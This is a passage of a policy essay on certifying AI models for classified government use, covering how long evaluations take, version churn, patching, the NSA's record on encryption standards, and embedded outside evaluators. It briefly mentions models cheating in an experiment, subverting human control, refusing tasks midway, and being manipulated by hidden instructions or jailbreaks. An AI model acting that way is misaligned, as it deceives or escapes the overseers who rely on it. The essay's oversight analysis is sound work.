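Even an accurate certificate for the report sorter would describe only one version of it, and the developer might release another before the certificate was ready. The four positions differ on how much this matters. A government ranking or a graded audit is useful only if its findings stay true long enough to guide a purchase. Supporters of approving each installation expect a local official to handle changes as they occur, while sceptics expect most grades to be out of date most of the time. Who is right depends on how long an evaluation takes and how often the system changes.

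### How long evaluations have taken

The NSA listed ten steps for getting a product through its commercial evaluation programme but didn't say how long any of them took. The security evaluation came ninth, after a questionnaire, a business case, a detailed proposal and a legal agreement.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, provides better evidence on Type 1 certification. It followed the Joint Tactical Radio System, a family of military radios that handled classified traffic. Work on a radio for ground vehicles began in June 2002. The Office of the Secretary of Defense later required the radio to operate in a wider network, and the NSA judged the design inadequate for that. GAO reported in 2006 that engineers had to redesign the hardware, which raised costs significantly.

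By January 2011 the estimated cost of research and development had risen by 69% to $1.7 billion, according to GAO's *Assessments of Selected Weapon Programs*. Officials called security the biggest remaining technical challenge and expected the NSA's final certification by the end of June. The certification came on 23 March 2012, eight days before the programme's cancellation took effect (Defense Daily's *NSA Approves First JTRS WNW-Capable Radio System*). The programme office, JPEO JTRS (2012), expected later radios to reuse the technology.

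An airborne radio in the same family did better. Its development began in 2004, and the NSA certified it on 9 March 2010, according to Aviation Today's *MIDS JTRS Receives NSA Certification* (2010). Both periods are much longer than the time spent on evaluation because they include years of engineering, and the ground radio began with none of its 20 critical technologies mature. Still, the ground radio shows that the requirements for a top grade can change while engineers are building the product.

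The figures are clearer for the Common Criteria, the international standard with levels EAL1 to EAL7. Daniel Kent of Cisco, which sold evaluated products, said in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) that the process should take six months at most but commonly took 10 to 18 months. Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007) reported studies in which a typical evaluation could take two years and cost $250,000. Estimates differ partly because people start counting at different points. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) says vendors count from the day they decide to seek a certificate, while laboratories count from the day they sign a contract. Vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents.

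GAO also heard from 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products. Ten said the products on the approved list were not the latest versions, but 15 reported benefits. Officials said that nearly every evaluation uncovered flaws, leading to two or three fixes on average. The delay was partly due to staffing. Between fiscal 2002 and February 2006, the number of products under evaluation rose from about 20 to 142, while in a single year the programme lost about ten of the validators who checked the laboratories' work.

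### The end of FIPS 140-2

In September 2026 every remaining certificate under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the federal standard for cryptographic modules, moved to a "historical" list. NIST explains that agencies may keep a historical module in existing systems but may not put it in new ones. The deadline applied to all modules, whether sound or faulty. Certificates under the new version, FIPS 140-3, normally last five years.

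Vendors had six years to prepare, but the queue was already long when the transition began. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* mentioned a "significant backlog" in September 2020, the month the programme began accepting products under the new standard. In July 2026, two months before the deadline, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing.

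FedRAMP told cloud providers whose new module was still in the queue that they could switch to it early or keep the historical one, but had to record either choice as a risk. The Election Assistance Commission, which runs a testing programme for voting systems, warned in June that the transition posed a challenge for this work (EAC's *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026)).

The queue has since shrunk. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 entries on 30 November, over a third fewer than FedRAMP's July figure for modules under review. Of the 172 modules it names, only 13 were waiting for a review to start. Another 52 were waiting for laboratories to answer reviewers' comments, so NIST is no longer the only cause of delay.

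Some modules spend most of their time in the queue waiting for review to begin. An Amazon module spent at least 377 days in the queue, 329 of them (87%) before anyone began to review it (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*). An Intel module spent at least 341 days there, including 250 (73%) waiting, according to sec-certs. An Entrust module that joined on 12 June 2026 moved faster. Sec-certs recorded that it had reached the comment stage by 24 November, after 165 days, while the Amazon module had taken 354 days to get that far.

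### How many versions behind

AI developers work on a much shorter cycle. Anthropic's Fable 5 was on the market by early June 2026, Fable 5.1 by September, and Fable 5.2 by November, which is about one new version every two and a half months. The table applies this pace to the evaluation times above, assuming that evaluators start work the day a version is released.

| Time to issue a certificate | Basis for the figure | Newer versions by then, roughly |
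|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | The example of an AAL-1 audit | Usually none |
| Six months | Kent's ideal for the Common Criteria (Nextgov) | 2 |
| About a year | The Amazon module's time in the FIPS 140 queue | 5 |
| 10 to 18 months | What Kent called common | 4 to 7 |
| Two years | A typical Common Criteria evaluation (Jackson) | 10 |

Starting the evaluation before release would help a little, but the government's 30-day early access covers less than half the time between versions. A five-year certificate, like those under FIPS 140-3, would last through 24 versions. If each evaluation took a year, certifying every version would require about five teams working at once on a single line of models.

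These figures come from one company's schedule over a few months, and a version number doesn't show how much has changed. They also leave out changes between versions, such as a new filter or tool. Even so, an evaluation that takes a year is too slow for a department that wants the newest model.

### The patching dilemma

A certificate covers only the version that the laboratory examined. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a certified encryption module and the vendor fixes it within a week. The fixed version has no certificate, and NIST says that data protected by unvalidated cryptography should be treated as plain text. An agency that uses the module must either keep running the flawed version or break the rules by installing the fix.

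Some agencies may make this choice without noticing. CIQ's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* advises customers to check which version is running, because automatic updates may have replaced the one they installed. CIQ has a commercial interest because it sells Linux software, but the advice is sensible. The rule for military radios was just as strict. According to GAO, once the NSA had certified the radio for aircraft and ships, any change would need another certification.

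Waiting for a certified fix becomes more dangerous as flaws appear more often. If researchers found one serious weakness a month and recertification took three months, a department that always waited would have about three known weaknesses in its system at any time. For language models, the rate may be higher than one a month, since skilled testers can find new jailbreaks in hours.

A certificate can also go out of date even if the product hasn't changed. Suppose researchers found a much faster way to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys. A device that relied on such keys would work exactly as before, but its owner would have less reason to trust it. Rules that reopen an evaluation only when the vendor changes something would not trigger a new one in this case.

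### What counts as a material change

A good test of a change's importance is whether it could make one of the certificate's claims false. The size of the change is a poor guide, since adding a single line of text changed how often Fable 5.2 cheated in the experiment described earlier. For the report sorter, the test would work as follows.

| Change | Claims it could undermine | What evaluators would repeat |
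|---|---|---|
| New weights | Everything about the model's behaviour | All tests of accuracy and all attacks |
| New standing instructions | Accuracy, and resistance to hidden instructions | The accuracy tests and a shorter round of attacks |
| A new tool or outside connection | The limits on what a mistake can damage | The safety case for the installation, before anyone turns the tool on |
| A looser filter | Resistance to misuse | The attacks that the filter used to block |
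| A fix to the program that checks clearances | That no analyst receives a report above their clearance | The proof and tests of that program |
| A new kind of report | The measured failure rate | The accuracy tests, on a sample of the new reports |
| A newly published attack | Any claim that assumed the attack was impractical | Tests against that attack |

A new tool may deserve the most caution. New weights might make the model misjudge more reports, but the harm is limited if it can only suggest where each report should go. If somebody lets it send email, the same mistake could leak a secret, even though the weights, and therefore their fingerprint, would be unchanged.

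### Re-evaluating only what changed

The Common Criteria programme already had a cheaper route for updates in 2006. A vendor could ask for validation of only the changes if it had first submitted a plan for maintaining the product. NIST kept accepting limited changes to modules certified under FIPS 140-2 after it stopped accepting new modules under that standard, but these changes did not extend a certificate's life.

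This works well when a product keeps its security functions in a few separate parts, which GAO noted can also make the original evaluation cheaper. For example, evaluators can examine a fix to the program that checks clearances without re-evaluating the rest of the product. A model's weights aren't divided this way. An engineer can compare two versions of a program line by line, but comparing two sets of weights doesn't reveal which behaviours have changed, so evaluators have to test the whole model again.

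The second round should cost less than the first. An expert would need 1,000 hours to work out the right answers for 30,000 reports, but that work is mostly done only once, since a computer can run a new model on the same reports and score it. Evaluators could also give the old and new versions 30,000 fresh reports and ask an expert to read only those on which the two versions disagree. If they disagreed on 2%, the expert would have 600 reports to read, which would take 20 hours at two minutes each. This method misses any mistake that both versions make, and successive versions from one developer probably share many. Testing the model's resistance to attack would remain expensive, because skilled people have to look for new weaknesses each time.

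### Certifying the developer's process

Evaluators could instead certify how a developer builds, tests and updates its models, which changes more slowly than the models do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends periodic deep assessments of areas such as governance and safety culture, with separate reviews after a new release or a serious incident. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. If one audit covered the five or so versions a developer might release in a year, it would cost at least $200,000 a version, close to Jackson's figure for one Common Criteria evaluation.

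There is some evidence that examining a process improves it. Officials at six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed products. But a careful developer can still release a faulty model. A process certificate could reasonably cover how the developer guards its weights and whether it tells customers about every change, but it could not replace the tests on the department's own reports.

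### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to be published with its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Software would monitor the model's behaviour and settings for changes. The report sorter's certificate might depend on the fingerprint of the weights, the standing instructions, the list of connected tools and a maximum failure rate. A computer could check the first three every hour at almost no cost.

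Measuring the model's failure rate requires people to check its judgments. Suppose experts check 1,000 randomly chosen reports a week, which takes about 33 hours. If the rate has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first week and about a 95% chance within three weeks. By then the model may have misjudged many other reports. A department that found this too slow would have to check more reports or rely more heavily on the safeguards around the model.

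When a certificate lapses, the office still has reports to sort the next morning. Officials under pressure will sign a waiver unless they have something else to use, such as the previous certified version or a team of human sorters. FedRAMP responded to the FIPS backlog by letting providers choose and making them record the risk, which is a reasonable model for urgent security fixes. A department could install a fix to a filter at once and give evaluators 30 days to examine it. In the top tier, new weights or tools should get no grace period, because they could introduce risks that nobody has examined.

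When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the scheme also depends on the developer to report changes, and a developer that could lose a contract has a reason to call a change minor.

### Freezing a version

A department can avoid that dependence by keeping a copy of the certified model on its own network and refusing updates. It then decides when anything changes and can compare the fingerprint itself. But it has to pay for hardware and staff, and the developer has to trust it to guard a copy of the weights. The department also goes without improvements. If it replaced the model once a year, after a six-month evaluation, each model would be six months old when it entered service and 18 months old when it left, or about two to seven versions behind.

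Whether it is acceptable to freeze a certified model depends on the job. Freezing suits a model that sorts reports, because the department has measured its failure rate on its own documents, and that rate doesn't rise when a better model comes out. It is a poor choice for defending a network against hackers, who may be using the latest models to find flaws. In that case, an official may have to accept a newer model with less evidence behind it and limit what it can access.

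A model's age matters even for the sorter, because the captured documents it reads could contain hidden instructions written by outsiders, and an isolated network does not keep those out. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak tests suggest that six months can make a large difference, so a frozen model could be much easier to manipulate than its successor. A top-tier user can accept an older model if the work doesn't require the newest abilities and the installation would contain the damage from a successful attack. The user should still install urgent fixes to the software around the model and start evaluating a replacement well before needing one.

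## Who could do the evaluating, and what they would need

Whoever evaluates the sorter's replacement must be able to examine the model closely, know how an enemy would attack it, keep secrets, and refuse to certify it even when a department is in a hurry. Supporters of a government ranking have in mind an agency like the NSA, while supporters of graded audits want accredited private evaluators. A civilian institute could also do it, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. Approving each installation separately would still require choosing an evaluator, because the local official has to rely on somebody's examination of the model. Sceptics would ask who pays the evaluator and who can overrule it.

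| | Security agency (NSA) | Civilian institute (CAISI) | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of attackers | The best, from its own operations | Whatever other agencies share | Good on criminals, weaker on states |
| Access to developers | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before wider release | Voluntary | By contract, which the developer can end |
| Secrecy | Can hold any secret, but publishes little | Can test in secret and publish the rest | Developers can redact reports |
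| Independence | From developers, but not from the government's buyers and spies | From developers, though NIST also has a duty to support business | Depends on who pays and who grants access |
| Capacity | Large, with many other duties | Small | Small teams |

### The NSA's record on encryption standards

The NSA breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it may be tempted to approve a standard that only it can break. People have suspected the NSA of this since the 1970s, with varying justification.

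In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for unclassified government data. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key. The proposed version included changes the NSA had recommended and had a 56-bit key, which left an attacker with 2⁷² times fewer keys to try. Critics also suspected a trapdoor. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that a congressional review concluded IBM had made the changes freely. Some of the NSA's suggestions seem to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack few people knew of at the time, which compares how pairs of slightly different messages are encrypted.

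The finished standard was harder to break through clever analysis but more vulnerable to someone trying every key. That combination suited an agency with more computing power than almost anyone else, although this doesn't prove the agency planned it.

By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 DES products. It then announced that it would stop endorsing them after 1988 and concentrate on its own classified hardware designs, which were incompatible with DES. Banks and other businesses that relied on DES worried about the cost of switching. The National Research Council counts this dispute among the reasons Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave NIST responsibility for standards and product evaluation outside classified work. NIST reapproved DES in 1988.

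The NSA kept some influence over NIST's work through a 1989 agreement with NIST. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later concluded that negotiations under the agreement could delay, change or stop a proposed NIST standard without notice or oversight. Officials at both agencies disagreed. A civilian evaluator that relies on the NSA for its knowledge of attackers could face the same problem.

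The Clipper chip brought the conflict between the NSA's two jobs into public view. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES, and officials feared that a mass market in such devices would defeat wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, a chip running a classified NSA algorithm called Skipjack. The government would arrange for a key to each chip to be stored securely, so that investigators with legal authority could listen. Almost every written comment opposed the plan, but NIST adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994.

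The government announced this back door openly, so it is not evidence of deceit. But the secret review had left a flaw in the design. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip protected its wiretap data with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try forged data until some of it passed, after about 65,536 attempts on average, and then make encrypted calls that investigators could not decrypt. Skipjack itself has held up better. After the government published it in 1998, cryptographers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but no practical attack on the full algorithm.

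Dual_EC_DRBG did the most damage to the NSA's reputation. It generates the random numbers from which devices make their keys, and NIST included it in a standard in 2006 with the agency's support. The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve with a special rule for adding its points together. The device holds a secret number *s*. It takes its output from *sQ*, which is *s* copies of *Q* added together, and its next secret number from *sP*. Somebody who sees the output shouldn't be able to work out the next secret number.

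Suppose, however, that whoever chose the points picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. Then:

*sP* = *s*(*dQ*) = *d*(*sQ*)

An eavesdropper who knows *d* can recover *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d* to get the device's next secret number, which is enough to compute every later output. The device drops 16 bits from each output, but that leaves at most 65,536 possibilities to try. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out in 2007 that this attack was possible. The standard did not explain how *P* and *Q* were chosen.

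In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led newspapers to report that the NSA had worked to plant weaknesses in encryption standards, including this one. That September, NIST advised against using the generator, and it later removed it from the standard. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knows *d*, but cryptographers widely believe that it does. Laboratories checked products against the standard, so they would have passed a product that copied the generator faithfully, including its suspicious points.

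The NSA has also repaired standards. In 1995 it had NIST replace SHA, a method of computing file fingerprints, with a slightly different version called SHA-1, citing a flaw it didn't describe. Three years later, French cryptographers published an attack on SHA that did not work on SHA-1. The NSA approves AES for the government's top secret information, so hiding a weakness in AES would put that information at risk.

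The NSA's judgement is therefore most trustworthy when American secrets depend on it, as they did with Type 1 products. Companies and foreign governments have more reason to doubt it. The conflict would arise whenever evaluators found a flaw in an AI model, such as a phrase that makes a popular model reveal its users' files. Telling the developer would make every American office that uses the model safer, but keeping quiet would give the agency a way into every foreign office that uses it. A certification scheme should settle this in advance by requiring evaluators to report such flaws to the developer within a fixed period.

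### The Pentagon as buyer and judge

An evaluator can also lose its independence to the customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language.

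Anthropic refused on 26 February. Five days later, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

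The Pentagon issued designations under two separate laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one of them unlawful. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found officials had wanted to punish the company publicly for criticizing the government. She saw no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

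On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to doubt whether the armed forces could rely on Claude, given its built-in limits and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not let the government blacklist a contractor for openly and honestly enforcing its own restrictions.

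Because the rulings concern different laws, both can stand for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

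Whichever court is right about the law, a label like this makes a poor security grade. The finding might have been different if Anthropic had signed the contract on 26 February, but a technical evaluator would have found the same weaknesses, because the weights, safeguards and servers would have been the same.

The majority's point about reliability still has some merit, since a commander needs to know whether a model will refuse a task halfway through an operation. Evaluators could measure this by giving the model several thousand lawful military tasks and reporting how often it declined, without judging whether its developer should impose such limits. The Pentagon could then buy from a supplier whose terms suit it, without having to find that the first developer poses a security risk.

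A buyer can also be too lenient. Officials who urgently want a model will be reluctant to fail it, particularly after Hegseth's memo telling them that speed wins. Moving the evaluation to the NSA would not fully solve either problem, because it is part of the Defense Department and its director ultimately answers to the same Secretary. The evaluator's findings need to reach someone the purchasing official cannot overrule.

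### A civilian institute

CAISI is outside the Pentagon and does not run spying operations. It tests frontier models for national security risks, sometimes in classified settings. Like the NSA under the June 2026 order, it depends on developers' cooperation, because no federal law requires them to submit their models.

There is a good argument for expanding the government's role in assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing a framework proposed by a frontier developer, notes that the framework assumes a private assessment industry built from scratch. It suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The UK AI Security Institute, whose work on jailbreaks and sandbagging is among the best public evidence on evaluation, shows that a government body can recruit skilled evaluators.

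The American institute, CAISI, would need to be much larger. If five developers each released five versions a year, roughly Anthropic's recent pace, and each evaluation took six months, twelve or thirteen evaluations would be under way at any time. With six people on each, CAISI would need about 75 specialists just to evaluate the models, and more to check each department's installation. At $300,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, the 75 would cost about $22.5 million a year.

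That is a small sum for the Pentagon but a large one for this field. For fiscal 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. In 2023, the British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its own institute. The NSA, by comparison, requested $10.8 billion for fiscal 2013, according to leaked budget papers, though only part of that was for protecting communications. These figures are old, but the gap between the NSA and the institutes is so wide that it probably remains.

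CAISI has also lacked stability. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would be its new director. NIST also has a mandate to support American commercial interests, and the National Research Council expected this to make it more attentive to business than the NSA. This helped the banks in the dispute over DES, but an AI developer that wanted a lenient grade could appeal to the same mandate.

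### When the audited company pays

Private evaluators have been gaining more access to developers' models and staff, but someone has to pay them. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If a finding loses the developer a defence contract, the auditor could lose up to $5 million in future fees, even if the audit contract guarantees payment whatever the result. Laboratories that test products under the Common Criteria face the same temptation to soften their findings.

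Brundage and colleagues therefore think a ban on payment by results is necessary but not sufficient. They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. In other fields, a firm is commonly considered too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A firm that audited only the five or so frontier developers would exceed both limits, because even if all paid equally, each would provide about 20% of its fees. It would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also work for other kinds of company.

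A better remedy is to change who pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues hoped for progress on this by the end of 2026. Every developer could, for example, pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditor for each audit. Developers would still bear the cost but could not reward leniency. Governments could also contribute. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments might support evaluators placed inside companies, including with funding, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

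METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure but leaves others. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

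METR's published work suggests that the ties have not stopped it from publishing criticism. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

A later case shows what an evaluator gains from seeing private documents. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

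Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop it from doing anything, and it needs Anthropic's permission to return. An evaluator in that position might soften a report without noticing.

Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when their employer has none. Many of the best-qualified evaluators used to work for AI developers, and some still hold shares. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for anyone moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. A long wait would exclude many of the few qualified people, so their proposal would let a recent employee work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical task. The lead auditor could hold no direct stake in the developer, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might also help, as it has in financial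 auditing.

Some of these rules appear in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard for evaluations of frontier AI. Evaluators who follow it must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their payment must not depend on the result. Disclosure only helps if somebody acts on it, however. Standard terms also make it harder for a developer to shop around for an auditor who asks for less access.

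That would fall to the body that Brundage and colleagues want to audit the auditors. They envisage a non-profit whose standards would need the government's final approval. It might also run a public website listing each developer's auditor and latest audit conclusions.

Licensing alone did little to discipline the Common Criteria laboratories, so the new body would have to repeat some audits itself. If it repeated one in ten, chosen at random, and always recognized carelessness, an auditor who did ten careless audits would have a 65% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Repeating one in four would raise the chance to 94%. The real chances would be lower because inspectors would miss some carelessness, and there is not yet a settled account of what a careful AI audit involves.

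### Who evaluates now, and with what rights

The longest-running arrangement of this kind is at Anthropic, and it is less than two months old. Six METR employees work in the company's offices on its equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance and, as EconoTimes notes, it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR is allowed to tell readers that Anthropic has required redactions and whether the findings depend on the redacted material. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, on narrower terms.

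OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has the largest known team. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six staff members will spend four months (24 person-months in total) investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control and whether the company would notice.

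METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than an assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might buy it.

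The rights vary considerably.

| Evaluator | Time and staff | What it can examine | Who can hold back its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Not settled by law | Models that developers submit | The government, for classified results |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk assessors do | Anthropic can redact set categories but cannot veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
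| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Samples from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Internal tests of alignment | The same |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Continuing work on training runs | Models' internal activity | The same |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the four evaluators had very narrow access and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such evaluations and that it expects to make the evaluations deeper over time.

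Under Apollo's terms, for example, its staff can talk to OpenAI employees on a list that OpenAI has approved, and they can ask for more names. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

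The right to explain what is missing from a report is valuable because it lets readers see that a conclusion rests on evidence they cannot check, but a top-tier buyer should have access to the full report. Officials with clearances could read it under the same secrecy rules as the evaluators, and refuse the certificate if the developer withheld it. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving unredacted reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators.

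### What a top-tier evaluator needs

Evaluators first need access to the model's weights, because some tests require further training of the model, and to the training records, because they are looking for planted data. METR was able to evaluate models from DeepSeek and Qwen without involving their developers because anyone can download those models, but the downloads don't include the training records. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a developer withholds records without a good reason, auditors draw the unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

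An evaluator with a copy of the weights is a new target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and used up a large amount of its credit, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. If a developer protects its weights to SL4 and gives a copy to an evaluator at SL2, a thief only has to defeat SL2. Testing on the developer's premises avoids the extra copy, but the developer might then watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure facilities that prevent leaks and stop the developer from spying on the tests. The government may have to build these facilities for the top tier.

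Evaluators need expertise that matches the system. The report sorter needs intelligence analysts to mark its answers, as well as people who can attack language models, inspect hardware and check the clearance program. But more expertise won't make up for missing methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her argument favours publishing the evidence so that other researchers can dispute it.

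Today's outside evaluators most lack the power to refuse a system; they can only publish. The NSA could deny a vendor its endorsement and a customer its keys, so its decisions had immediate effects. For classified work, the government could use its contracts to give evaluators similar power, by forbidding any department to run a top-tier system without a current certificate and letting the evaluator suspend certificates. A vendor should then have a right to see the evaluator's reasons and appeal to someone outside the department buying the system.

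Liability would give evaluators a reason to use that power. The NSA disclaimed any warranty on the products it endorsed, and a careless AI evaluator today would probably lose little beyond its reputation. But if one missed jailbreak could ruin an evaluator, competent evaluators would turn down the work. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting evaluators who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, which would leave negligent ones liable. Developers also need to remain liable. The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability for severe harm the hardest part of the framework it reviewed, because it appears there only as a principle.

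| Requirement | Minimum for the top tier | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, training records, staff, and the deployed system | Partly: a few evaluators have it by agreement, none by right |
| Cleared staff | Enough to see both the threats and the department's documents | In government, but not at the scale needed |
| Secure computing | Protection at least equal to the developer's, with tests hidden from the developer | Partly: in government and on developers' premises |
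| Expertise | Specialists in attacks, hardware, interpretability and the work the system will do | Yes, but scattered across many organizations |
| Reporting | A full report to the buyer, and a public summary that explains any redactions | Partly: some evaluators may explain redactions |
| Power | Authority to refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate | No |
| Liability | Penalties for negligence, with protection for honest mistakes | No settled rule |
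| Funding | Several years' money that neither the developer nor the buying office can cut | No |
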